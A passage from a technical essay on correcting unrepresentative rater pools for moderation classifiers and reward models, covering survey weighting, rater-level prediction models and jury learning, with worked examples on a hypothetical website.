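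Inviting people at random doesn't guarantee a representative sample, because some people are more likely to reply than others. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) examined three panels recruited by random sampling, and all three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 percentage points. Voters seem more willing to answer surveys, and members with strong views on moderation may be more willing to reply to the website.

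An easier check is to add questions from a good national survey and compare the answers. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes a project in which Americans helped set objectives for how chatbots should handle mental-health questions. The sample roughly matched US adults on gender, age and party, but only 19% of participants were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% of adults in a 2023 national survey. The sample was therefore atypical in an attitude closely related to the project's subject.

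The project had some protection against this skew. It kept an objective only if more than 75% of participants supported it overall and estimated support exceeded 66% in every segment, including segments defined by optimism about AI. The threshold for each segment applies however few sceptics take part, but it corrects for their absence only if those who took part resemble those who stayed away.

A rater pool can match the population on questions with known answers and still be unrepresentative on others, so these questions are better for detecting a bad pool than for confirming a good one. In the 2023 comparison, Pew Research Center also tested three samples of people who had volunteered online. All three were accurate on how people had voted in 2020, but on average they overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 percentage points. The questions should therefore be closely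 related to the rating task. For rating offensive language, a question about attitudes to free speech would be more useful than one about home ownership.

Operators can also calculate the estimate with several sets of weighting traits. If adding party or education changes it a lot, the smaller set left out a trait that matters. If the estimate barely changes, every set may still omit the same important trait. The population figures must also describe the group that the ratings are meant to represent. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed users of AI assistants, and explains that weighting them to resemble all adults would "inject bias rather than remove it". The website should likewise weight its raters to match its members, not the census.

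Sometimes the suspect trait is known for the raters but not for the population. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) proposes trying different values for the missing population figure. Suppose many B members rate another comment, and 80% of them have reported comments to the moderators before. Of these reporters, 90% call the new comment harmful, compared with 40% of the other B raters. Group B's share is then 0.80, and with group A at 0.25 the weighted share is 0.525. If a proportion $x$ of all B members are reporters, the corrected share is

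$$0.5\times0.25+0.5\,(0.40+0.50x)=0.325+0.25x,$$

which falls below one half when $x$ is less than 0.70. The operators no longer have to wonder in general whether their raters are typical. They need to find out whether at least 70% of B members have ever reported a comment, and the site's own records should contain the answer.

### Weighting the test as well as the training

A team that weights its training data may still test the model on unweighted ratings. If the website's classifier learned to predict 0.625 for the comment, a test against the raw share of 0.40 would count the correction as an error.

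*Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of weighting at the two stages. The researchers trained models to predict diabetes from age and body mass index, using a US health survey that deliberately includes extra older people. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person with diabetes than to a random person without it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

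For a fixed model, weighting the evaluation raised AUROC from 0.743 to 0.775. For a second type of model, weighting the training made no difference to AUROC under unweighted evaluation. Under weighted evaluation it added 0.021, but the confidence intervals overlapped. In another experiment, which used cross-validation to test a model on people left out of its training, weighted training did slightly worse than unweighted. Weighted evaluation again raised AUROC by about 0.03. Oh and colleagues conclude that a team that can make only one change should weight the evaluation.

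The unweighted score measures how well the model ranks the people in the sample, and the weighted score measures how well it ranks the population, so the higher score does not mean that weighting improved the model. Weighting the score changed the reported result more than the choice of training method did.

The evidence comes from one survey and a task with two predictors. AUROC measures only ranking, so it could miss a gain in calibration like the one Eckman and colleagues found. The health survey's designers also knew each person's chance of being selected, whereas a developer has to guess why people joined a rater pool. If those guesses are wrong, weighting both the training and test ratings introduces the same error into both, so the model will pass the test despite the error.

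### Better recruitment or later adjustment

Bradley and colleagues conclude that careful recruitment is at least as important as weighting. Other comparisons support this conclusion. After weighting, the average error across 28 benchmarks in the 2023 comparison was 2.6 points for the randomly recruited panels and 5.8 points for the volunteer samples. The best adjustment that Mercer and colleagues tested reduced average bias in volunteer samples only from 8.4 to 6 points.

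Suppose that ratings from volunteers still have a bias of 6 points after weighting. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a random sample of about 70 people has a standard error of 6 points, so it would be roughly as accurate as even a very large pool of volunteers. The random sample would therefore be good value even at many times the price per rating.

This calculation favours recruitment when there are few questions. To get 70 random ratings for each of 10,000 comments, the operators would need 700,000 ratings. With a more realistic ten per comment, the standard error is about 16 points, which is a bigger problem on any one comment than a bias of 6 points. It makes sense to use the cheaper pool for most of the training data and spend the recruitment budget on a random sample for testing. For example, 400 members rating 25 comments each would provide 50 ratings for each of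 200 comments.

They should keep that sample separate instead of mixing it into the pool. *The Accuracy of Measurements*, which compared US surveys on 40 benchmark variables, found that random samples were the most accurate, volunteer samples were the least accurate, and blends of the two fell in between.

The random sample can also help correct the pool. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, studied a survey of 60,000 Americans matched to the adult population. Before any weighting, the survey still underestimated Donald Trump's 2024 vote share, with a typical error of 13 points across the states. Subtracting a bias estimated from the 2016 survey reduced the error to 5 points. The website could similarly measure how far its B raters differ from B members on 200 comments and adjust its estimates for the rest. Chooi cautions that the method worked because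 the bias was similar in both elections. The website's adjustment would fail if the gap were different for new kinds of comments.

Screening is a cheaper way to improve a volunteer pool, but it can make estimates less accurate. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways to remove people who answer dishonestly. Trap questions and an automated screening service improved the data somewhat, while matching respondents to voter records removed genuine people and increased the error. All three made the overestimate of Democratic support in 2024 slightly worse. The bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Trump, and their false answers had partly offset another bias, much as the website's two errors offset each other.

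Random recruitment produces few raters from small groups. A random sample of 400 members would include about four from a group that makes up 1% of the site, and recruiting more at random is expensive. If the site records who belongs to the group, the operators can invite its members at a higher rate and weight their answers down afterwards. Because the operators set the invitation rates, they would know these weights exactly, but the weights would not correct for members who ignore the invitation.

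## Predicting how an individual rater would judge a new item

Weighting can only use ratings that people have already given. Ten of the website's 1,000 raters judged the comment, and nobody has judged the comments members will post tomorrow. Such gaps are normal. In one dataset, 506 raters judged whether social-media replies were ironic, and the average rater labelled about 1% of the 12,017 training items.

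A rater-level model fills these gaps by predicting how one rater would judge a new item, based on that rater's other judgments. The operators could use it to predict the verdicts of all 200 B raters on the comment instead of relying on the two who saw it. MRP also makes predictions for missing people, but it gives everyone with the same traits the same prediction.

### Ways to represent a rater

One early design gives each rater a separate output. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) describes three versions, which Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues introduced in 2022. The first trains a separate model for each rater. The second trains a single model to predict the whole list of raters' labels. In the third, all raters share the layers that process the text, and each rater has a small final layer that predicts that person's label.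 Everyone's ratings help train the shared layers, but each final layer learns from only one person's ratings, which is a problem when that person has rated few items. Zhang and Çöltekin tried the third version on a hate-speech dataset with over 2,300 raters and about ten training ratings per rater.

Another design stores a short list of numbers, called a vector, for each rater. The model combines the vector with the text, and all raters share the same final layer. Training adjusts the vectors, so raters who judge alike tend to get similar ones. Raters who join later have no trained vector. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a finding by Deng and colleagues that, for these raters, models with rater vectors did no better than a text-only model.

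Developers who use a language model can include information about the rater in its input. Orlikowski and colleagues put the rater's identification number, traits or both before the text to be judged. The number carries no information until training links it to that person's rating habits. Developers can also include some of the rater's past judgments as examples, which works for anyone who has already judged a few items.

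Reward models for chatbots often use a low-rank design, in which each person is a short list of weights over shared scoring functions. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give person $i$'s score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}w_{ib}\,R_b(x,y),$$

where the $B$ scoring functions $R_b$ are the same for everyone. The weights $w_{ib}$ belong to the person, are never negative and add up to 1. The probability that the person prefers one reply to another depends on the difference in scores, as in an ordinary reward model.

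Suppose one scoring function favours detail and the other favours brevity. The first of two replies scores 2 points higher on detail and 1 point lower on brevity. For a rater whose weights are 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on brevity, the score gap is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, so the model predicts an 80% chance that this rater prefers the first reply. With the weights reversed, the gap is −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

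The developer fits the scoring functions and everyone's weights together. Bose and colleagues average each person's errors before summing across people, so people who rate a lot don't dominate. To add a new person, the developer keeps the scoring functions fixed and estimates only that person's weights.

Related methods differ mainly in how they find the weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recommends far more shared parameters than personal ones, so that a model can adapt to someone quickly. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), the system uses its uncertainty to choose which pairs of replies to show a new person, then fits the weights by logistic regression. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a probability distribution for each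 user from a few of that user's answers and derives the weights from that distribution.

The shared functions limit whom a low-rank model can represent. Because the weights in LoRe cannot be negative, the predicted gap between a person's scores for two replies always lies between the smallest and largest gaps that the shared functions produce. If every function scores the first reply higher, the model predicts that every possible person prefers it. A model whose functions were learned from a narrow pool can therefore be unable to represent opinions that are common outside it.

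### Known raters and new raters

Developers can test a rater-level model on new items judged by raters in its training data, or on judgments by new raters. Good results on the training raters show that the model can fill in missing judgments within the pool, but only a test on new raters can show whether it predicts the judgments of people outside the pool.

Bose and colleagues ran both tests on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries. They trained on 643 people and held out another 643 as new raters. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each method predicted the preferred reply. PAL, an earlier method, describes each person as a mixture of typical users.

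| | Known raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

PAL and LoRe look equally good on known raters, but PAL does worse than a single shared reward model on new ones.

The models in this experiment estimated each new rater's preferences from about four comparisons that the rater supplied. LoRe's result therefore shows that a developer can add a person to the model using only a few answers, but not that the model can predict someone who has answered nothing. In another of the paper's tests, LoRe was about 94% accurate on simulated people, but their preferences were weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models, which built the method's main assumption into the simulation.

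To correct for a population that is absent from the pool, a model must predict how people would judge an item without having any of their ratings. Usually the developer knows only their traits, such as age and country. Predicting how the other 198 B raters for the website would judge a comment is easier, because they have rated other comments. But they belong to the pool, so even accurate predictions will reproduce any self-selection bias.

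### Identity works better than traits

Orlikowski and colleagues ran both tests in *Beyond Demographics*, and the new raters in their study supplied no ratings. The data consisted of 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, covering how intimate or positive tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were, and whether chatbot conversations were safe.

The team trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from four different inputs: the text alone; the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education; the text with the rater's ID number; and the text with both the demographic details and the ID number. It trained each version 30 times with different random seeds, which made small differences easier to distinguish from chance. It scored the predictions by average F1, giving every point on the rating scale equal weight, however rarely people use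 it.

For raters in the training data, adding traits such as age and education improved the predictions on all five tasks. Adding the rater's identification number improved them much more, and adding traits to the number made little further difference. For new raters, neither traits nor numbers improved predictions more than negligibly over the text alone. The numbers could not have helped, since they were not in the training data. But if the model had learned how traits affect ratings, that knowledge should have carried over to new people.

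To find out why traits had helped with known raters, the researchers compared raters with a unique combination of the four traits to raters with a common one. In the sentiment data, 86 raters were white women in their fifties with some college education, while many other combinations described only one person. Traits helped most for raters with a unique combination and gave no consistent gain for those with a common one. A unique combination apparently let the model recognise a person whose ratings it had already learned.

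Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people with rare combinations have had experiences that affect their judgments more. Even then, a model could not easily apply what it learned from one such person to others, because no one else in the data shares the combination.

All the raters were from the United States, and the four traits did not include political views, which limits what we can conclude about culture from the study. The main experiments used only one model, though a smaller check with Mistral 7B on two tasks gave the same pattern for known raters.

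The result agrees with an earlier study, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), in which Orlikowski and three co-authors examined one trait at a time in a dataset of toxicity ratings. They gave each category of a trait, such as an age band, its own layer in a neural network. The resulting models predicted ratings no better than models that ignored the traits or assigned raters to groups at random. The title refers to the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from a group's average.

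Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found the opposite in 2023. Adding raters' traits to the text improved predictions of individual ratings, while adding identification numbers made the predictions worse than those from the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences in datasets and model designs may explain the conflicting results, but they leave the question open.

### A paper that found large gains from traits

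Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reply to the 2023 study, arguing that one trait at a time cannot capture a person's social background and that the 2023 design had too little data for each of its layers. They used the same toxicity data and a hate-speech dataset, both of which record political ideology and sexuality as well as age, gender, race and education. Their method turns each person's full set of traits into a vector. During training, it moves the vectors of people who gave a text the same label closer together and moves the vectors of people who disagreed further apart.

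The method had an F1 score of 0.725 on hate speech, compared with 0.415 for a model that used only the text, and 0.645 on toxicity, compared with 0.486. These gains are far larger than those Orlikowski and colleagues found in either study, but much of the difference comes from how the researchers tested the models.

The experiment divided the data by text, not by rater. All but one of the 2,316 hate-speech raters appeared in the training data, so the model could again have used the traits to identify individual raters. Gender, age band, education, race and sexuality allow 576 combinations, even with race reduced to white or non-white and sexuality to straight or not. Ideology multiplies that number, so many raters probably had a unique combination. The method would also make identifying raters more useful, because it adjusts the vectors to fit the raters' own past labels. A version with the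 rater's identification number in the input would have shown how much of the gain came from recognising individual raters, but the experiment did not include one.

The published counts imply that 891 of the 2,656 raters in the toxicity test set were not in the training set, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

The text-only model was also a weak baseline because it learned from majority labels, while the models with traits learned from individual ratings, and the test scored all of them on individual ratings. The gain therefore combines the effects of traits and of a different training target. The gain shrank when Zhang and Çöltekin repeated the experiment with two other encoders (pretrained models that turn text into numbers).

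| Encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with traits | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT (main results) | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

On hate speech, the gain with the other encoders is only about 0.01, less than the typical variation between training runs. Labeling every text hateful would have scored higher than 0.415. It would catch all 4,415 "hateful" ratings among the 10,359 in the test, for an F1 score of about 0.60.

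The gain on toxicity is still 0.03 to 0.04 with the other encoders, and it may be real. Ideology could be part of the reason, because it is closer to a person's beliefs than age or race is. People whose learned vectors were similar shared an education level or ideology more than twice as often as chance would predict, but shared a race only 1.2 to 1.4 times as often. This fits Sap and colleagues' finding that beliefs predict ratings better than race does.

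*Beyond Demographics* used combinations of traits without separate layers and still found almost no gain for new raters, so the reply's criticism of separate layers doesn't apply to it. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Traits can improve predictions for raters already in the data, but Zhang and Çöltekin did not show that traits improve predictions for new raters. A fairer comparison would include ideology, train the text-only model on individual ratings and test only on new raters.

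### The 2025 shared task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the third edition of Learning with Disagreements, a series of competitions in which teams model rater disagreement using the same data. One task was to predict individual raters' judgments. The raters had judged whether replies were ironic, how sarcastic a response was, whether two questions meant the same thing, and whether one sentence followed from another.

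In the table, lower scores are better. The scores for irony and inference are error rates, and those for sarcasm and paraphrase are the average distance from the person's true rating, as a share of the scale.

| | Raters | Training ratings per rater | Most frequent label | Overall winner | Best on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 120 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
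| Paraphrase | 4 | 400 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 4 | about 360 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

The systems did best where there were only four raters, each with hundreds of ratings and written explanations. On irony, the winning system's error rate was only 2.7 percentage points lower than that of a rule that always gave the most frequent label, and no other team did significantly better than that rule. The number of ratings per person can't fully explain these differences, because the gain was larger for sarcasm, with only 29 ratings per person. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and the paraphrase and inference tests had just 50 items each.

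Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe the winning system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. They trained a language model to continue a list of one rater's judgments and gave it between 16 and 35 of that person's past ratings, on average, before each new item. With only one past rating in the input, the irony error rose from 0.289 to 0.305 and the paraphrase error from 0.119 to 0.216. Removing the rater's demographic traits raised the irony error to 0.295 and made no significant difference on the other datasets, but another team found nationality and ethnicity useful in a smaller model.

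Past behaviour was also the better predictor in a study of Reddit users. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) reports that five of a person's comments on similar topics predicted their verdicts better than anything they had disclosed about themselves. Demographic facts were the most useful kind of disclosure.

These models learn, in part, how a person uses the rating scale. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), whose system came second, gave language models ten of each rater's past labels. One of the paraphrase raters used the score 0 much more often than the others, and the models reproduced this habit. But the models often predicted unanimous agreement on seemingly simple items that divided people. Reproducing a rater's habits may therefore improve a model's score without capturing what that rater finds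 ironic or offensive.

Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore measured how well models predict known raters, and its results don't carry over to a population absent from the training data.

Predictions are also less accurate for some known raters than for others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for people who disagreed more with other raters. This is partly to be expected, since a model that is unsure about a person tends to predict the common view. It is still a serious problem for correcting a skewed pool, because if B raters often disagree with the majority, the model will probably be least accurate for the group whose judgments the operators most need.

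Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant link between how few ratings a person had given and the size of the prediction errors for that person. They compared different people within a dataset, so this doesn't mean that extra ratings from the same person are useless. When Sorensen and Choi removed examples from a person's input, the predictions for that person got worse.

### What this means for weighting

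Raters' traits can help to estimate average ratings even when they barely help to predict individual ones. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), which shares an author with the 2026 reply, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained language models on three datasets of offensiveness and safety ratings. Adding traits did not improve predictions of individual ratings, but it improved estimates of the share of all raters who found a text offensive, reducing their mean squared error from 0.120 to between 0.075 and 0.095.

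Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing a person's judgment into a part that can be predicted from the text and the person's traits, and a part that is personal. If the personal parts are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, averaging over $n$ people reduces that variance to $\sigma^2/n$, which makes the small effects of traits easier to see.

Some of the improvement may come simply from letting the model's answers vary between raters of the same text. Without traits, the trained models gave the same yes-or-no answer for every rater of a text, so the estimated share was always 0 or 1. If 40% of people find a text offensive, an estimate of 0 has a squared error of 0.16. A model that assigned "offensive" to a random 40% of raters would have no error in the estimated share, even though its answers would not reflect how traits affect judgment. Giving the model shuffled traits would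 help to separate this effect from the benefit of using each rater's real traits.

The same paper measured how much of the disagreement about a text each trait explains. The maximum was 6.2% in a dataset with raters from 21 countries, and 1.7% and 2.6% in the other two. These figures limit what weighting can do. Weighting changes an average by at most

$$\eta\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_{\text{eff}}}-1},$$

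where $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in the pool's answers that the weighting groups explain, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is Kish's effective sample size. With two groups, the change is exactly this large. For the website's comment, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6}\approx0.49$ and the square root is $\sqrt{10/6.4-1}=0.75$.

| Share of variation explained by group | Change from weighting | Weighted share, starting from 0.40 |
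|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (the ten actual ratings) | 0.225 | 0.625 |
| 6.2% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 1.7% | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Weighting reversed the website's verdict because group membership explained an unusually large part of the disagreement. If the trait had explained as little as those in the three datasets, the verdict would have remained "not harmful". The effective sample size would still have fallen from 10 to 6.4, so weighting reduces precision by the same amount however little the trait explains.

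The percentages from the three datasets are averages over many texts, and each is for a single trait. Several traits together can explain more, and so can one trait on a particular text. Orlikowski and colleagues note that traits seem to matter most when the content concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ raters judge homophobic comments. A nine-point change would also be enough to reverse a close verdict.

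The operators can use their own ratings to estimate the share of variation that traits explain before they decide which traits to weight on. They should use many comments and correct for chance, as Wang and colleagues did, because with only ten ratings, even splitting the raters into two groups at random would explain 11% of the variation on average.

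## Composing a jury from modelled raters

With a rater-level model, the website's operators can predict how each of their 1,000 raters would judge every comment. They still have to combine those predictions into one decision, and a plain average would reflect the pool's 80:20 split. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that whoever deploys the classifier should choose a panel and let its predicted votes decide. They argue that no classifier can satisfy everyone when people disagree about what is toxic, so someone has to choose whose labels it follows. In ordinary training, the make-up of the pool determines this by default.

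### From seats to a verdict

The operator starts with twelve empty seats, the default size of a jury in American courts.

1. The operator allots each seat to a trait or combination of traits, such as "conservative" or "Black woman".
2. The software fills the seats with raters drawn at random from those in the dataset who fit.
3. The model predicts how each of the twelve would rate the comment.
4. The software combines the predictions, by majority vote for labels and by averaging for scores.
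5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 with new draws, 100 times in the experiments, and takes the median jury's result as the verdict.

The median limits the error caused by a few badly modelled raters, who affect only the juries they sit on. It helps little if the model is wrong about most raters in the same direction.

Suppose the model predicts that one in four of the website's A raters would call the comment harmful, and that every B rater would. A jury of ten A raters and two B raters then has an average "harmful" share of

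$$\frac{10\times0.25+2\times1.00}{12}=0.375,$$

so the comment stays up. With six seats each, the share is 0.625 and the verdict is "harmful".

Gordon and colleagues calculate a jury's verdict from ratings that its jurors gave to other comments. Unlike court jurors, these jurors never meet, so they cannot raise points that the others missed.

### The network and its data

The design comes from recommender systems, which use a person's other ratings to predict how they would rate a film. A film service can also use other viewers' ratings of the film, but nobody has rated a new comment, so the model must rely on the text. BERTweet, a language model pretrained on English tweets, turns the comment into a vector. The system joins this to a vector for the rater and vectors for the rater's groups. Ratings from everyone in a group help train its vector, which is useful when individuals have rated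 few comments. The rater's own vector captures how that person differs from the groups.

The joined vector, $x_0$, enters a deep and cross network. The "deep" part consists of ordinary neural-network layers. The "cross" part multiplies features together, and in the standard design each layer computes

$$x_{l+1}=x_0\odot(W_l\,x_l+b_l)+x_l,$$

where $x_l$ is the layer's input, $W_l$ and $b_l$ are learned numbers, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Such products let the network learn, for instance, that a rater's politics matter more for comments about an election than for comments about football. The final output is one number, the predicted rating.

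Gordon and colleagues trained the network on a dataset that Kumar and colleagues published in 2021. It has 107,620 social-media comments and 17,280 raters, who scored toxicity from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Most comments have ratings from five people, and each rater scored at least 20 comments. If any score of 1 or more counts as "toxic", the raters disagreed 35.9% of the time.

### How accurate the predictions are

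On 5,000 comments not in the training data, the model's predictions differed from each person's actual rating by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which gives one answer per comment, had an error of 0.90. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports that always guessing the average rating in this dataset gives an error of about 1.05.

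The standard classifier was least accurate for Black raters, and the new model removed most of the difference between groups.

| Average error | Standard classifier | Jury-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Gordon and colleagues also trained a version that was given each rater's groups but not the rater's identity. Its error was 0.81. Group traits therefore account for at most 0.09 of the 0.29-point improvement, and the other 0.20 came from including each rater's identity.

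That recognition was possible because the test used new comments, not new raters. The 24,545 test ratings came from 11,262 people, or about two each. Everyone had rated at least 20 comments, so nearly all of these people must have had other ratings available for training. The error of 0.61 therefore measures how well the model can fill in missing judgments within the pool. For a person outside the pool, 0.81 is a better estimate, but the true error may be higher because a rare combination of traits can still identify a rater. Xu and colleagues count about 2,500 combinations among some 17,000 raters in this dataset.

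The researchers then tested whole juries. No comment had twelve raters, so they took 550 comments with ten raters each and treated each comment's raters as a jury. The predicted average differed from the actual average by 0.27 points. The standard classifier's error on combined ratings was 0.41, but the paper doesn't make clear whether this figure comes from the same 550 comments. If it comes from comments with five raters, the classifier had a harder task, because an average of five ratings varies more by chance than an average of ten.

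The jury error also contains a clue about shared mistakes. If the model's errors for different raters have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging over $n$ jurors should reduce the error from 0.61 to roughly

$$0.61\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

If the modelled jurors' errors were independent, a jury of ten would have an error of 0.19. The actual error is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11 between the jurors' errors. This is a rough estimate, since the two errors it is based on come from different sets of comments. If it is right, even a very large jury would have an error of about 0.20, because extra jurors can't cancel a mistake that the model makes about all of them.

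### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 online community moderators, all under 35 and mostly from Discord, to see what juries people would compose. Each moderator looked at sample comments and filled the twelve seats of a jury for an imaginary platform, choosing each juror's race, gender and political affiliation. Two moderators had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone", so the analysis excludes their juries and covers the remaining 16.

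The moderators gave non-White jurors about nine of twelve seats, 2.9 times their share of the dataset. The dataset's raters were 74% White, so a proportional jury would have had about nine White jurors. The share of non-binary jurors rose by a factor of 31.5, which was possible only because they made up no more than about 3% of the dataset.

When the moderators explained their choices, 13 mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten said they had given priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. They were not trying to match a population, which is what a survey statistician would do.

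On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's verdicts. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose verdicts were reversed, compared with 37.2% for other comments.

Part of the 13.6% may be due to a difference between models rather than the moderators' choice of seats. The juries and the standard verdicts came from different models, which can disagree about borderline comments even when they represent the same people. Running the jury model with the dataset's own mix of raters would have separated the two effects, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

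No one tested whether the new verdicts were better, either. For the raters selected to fill the moderators' seats, the jury model's error was 0.62, against 1.05 for the standard classifier. The jury model therefore represented those raters more accurately, but this doesn't show that the moderators had chosen the right ones. In a survey, participants said how legitimate they found jury learning compared with an ordinary algorithm, but nobody asked the people who had written the comments, or the groups the comments targeted, whether they accepted the changed verdicts.

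### Conditional juries

A jury's composition can depend on the comment being rated. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, six seats are fixed and the other six go to women if the comment contains the hashtag #metoo, or to Black jurors if it contains #blm. This puts members of a group on the jury when the content concerns them, which is also when raters' traits seem to affect ratings most.

The rule that recognises the topic then affects the decision. A hashtag rule misses a post that attacks women without using a hashtag. The example code also stops at the first match, so a post with both hashtags would get six extra women and no seats reserved for Black jurors.

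Suppose the website gives four seats to each group and the last four to whichever group a comment is about. If the software classifies the comment as about B, the jury has four A raters and eight B raters, and the share is 0.75. If it classifies the comment as about A, the share is 0.50, a tie, even though the predicted opinions are the same.

### Counterfactual juries

An operator may also want to know how different a jury would have to be to reach the opposite verdict. Let $p_k$ be the number of seats that group $k$ has now, $p_k^*$ its number in the altered jury, and $s_k$ the group's average predicted rating. To reverse a verdict of "not harmful", the software solves

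$$\min_{p^*}\sum_k(p_k-p_k^*)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_k p_k^*=12,\quad\frac{1}{12}\sum_k p_k^*\,s_k>t,$$

where $t$ is the threshold for "harmful" and the seats must be whole numbers.

For the website, $t$ is 0.5. Starting from ten A raters and two B raters, moving one seat from A to B raises the share by 0.75/12, or 0.0625. Moving two seats gives a share of exactly 0.50, so reversing the verdict takes at least three, which gives 0.5625.

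This answer assumes the predictions are exact. If only 60% of B raters would actually object, the starting share is 0.31 and reversing the verdict takes seven seats. Squaring the differences can also lead the software to change more jurors than necessary when there are many groups. Moving two seats from one group to another gives a sum of 2² + 2² = 8, while moving one seat within each of three separate pairs of groups gives only 6, so the software would change three jurors rather than two.

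### How a jury differs from a weighted average

Over many draws, the average share of "harmful" votes on a jury is

$$\sum_k\frac{p_k}{12}\,s_k.$$

This is poststratification with seat shares in place of population shares. The jury of six and six gives 0.625, the same result as weighting the ten real ratings. If the seats match the target population and the operator averages the votes, the jury differs from weighting only by adding predictions for raters who hadn't seen the comment. Unrepresentative B raters would also skew the jury's share, just as they skewed the weighted one.

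Seats also represent groups less precisely than weights do. On a twelve-seat jury, each seat carries 8.3% of the vote, so a group that makes up 1% of the members gets either no vote or about eight times its share.

Drawing many juries shows how much a small panel's verdict would depend on who happened to sit on it, which an average can't show. The table assumes that each juror votes yes or no.

| A seats | B seats | Average share | Juries with a "harmful" majority | Tied juries |
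|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.375 | 8% | 15% |
| 9 | 3 | 0.44 | 17% | 23% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 32% | 31% |
| 7 | 5 | 0.56 | 56% | 31% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.625 | 82% | 18% |

With seven A seats and five B seats, 44% of juries would fail to reach a "harmful" majority, so the operators might send the comment to a human. The 82% in the last row reflects only chance in which jurors are drawn. It doesn't account for errors in the model or for how the pool was assembled, so it isn't the probability that "harmful" is the right verdict.

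Applying a threshold to each juror's prediction can make a jury's verdict differ from the average prediction. Suppose the model gives every A rater a 25% chance of saying "harmful", and the software records each juror's likelier answer. All six A jurors then vote "not harmful", and the jury of six and six is tied, even though its average predicted probability of "harmful" is 0.625. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Supernotes* when they simulated juries to judge fact-checking notes. Recording the likeliest answer produced too many "helpful" votes, so they drew each juror's vote at random according to the predicted probabilities. This brought the juries' scores closer to the real ones.

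With a rating scale, the choice between averaging and voting also matters. Gordon and colleagues call a comment toxic if the jury's average is at least 1. If nine jurors give a score of 0 and three give 4, the average is exactly 1 and the comment is toxic, although three-quarters of the jury saw nothing wrong with it. Under a majority vote, it would not be toxic. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which proposes benchmarks based on juries, warns of a danger in each approach, since majority rules risk a tyranny of the majority and rules that add up everyone's utility can give fanatics too much influence.

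Gordon and colleagues' interface also shows dissent. The operator can see how each juror would vote, where they stand within the group, what they said about other comments and how often the model mispredicts their votes. A single figure of 0.625 doesn't show that a quarter of group A agrees with B.

However, this dissent is itself a prediction, and it seems to be harder to predict than a verdict. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) trained a different rater-level model on the same toxicity data. The model predicted the majority verdict of a comment's five raters with 87% accuracy. Using a simulated panel of 100 randomly chosen raters, it predicted whether a comment would split the five raters three to two with 70% accuracy. A rule that never predicted a split would have done equally well, because only 30% of comments had one. The model was still better than chance at ranking comments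 by how divisive they were, so an operator could use it to decide which comments to check first.

### Ways a jury can mislead

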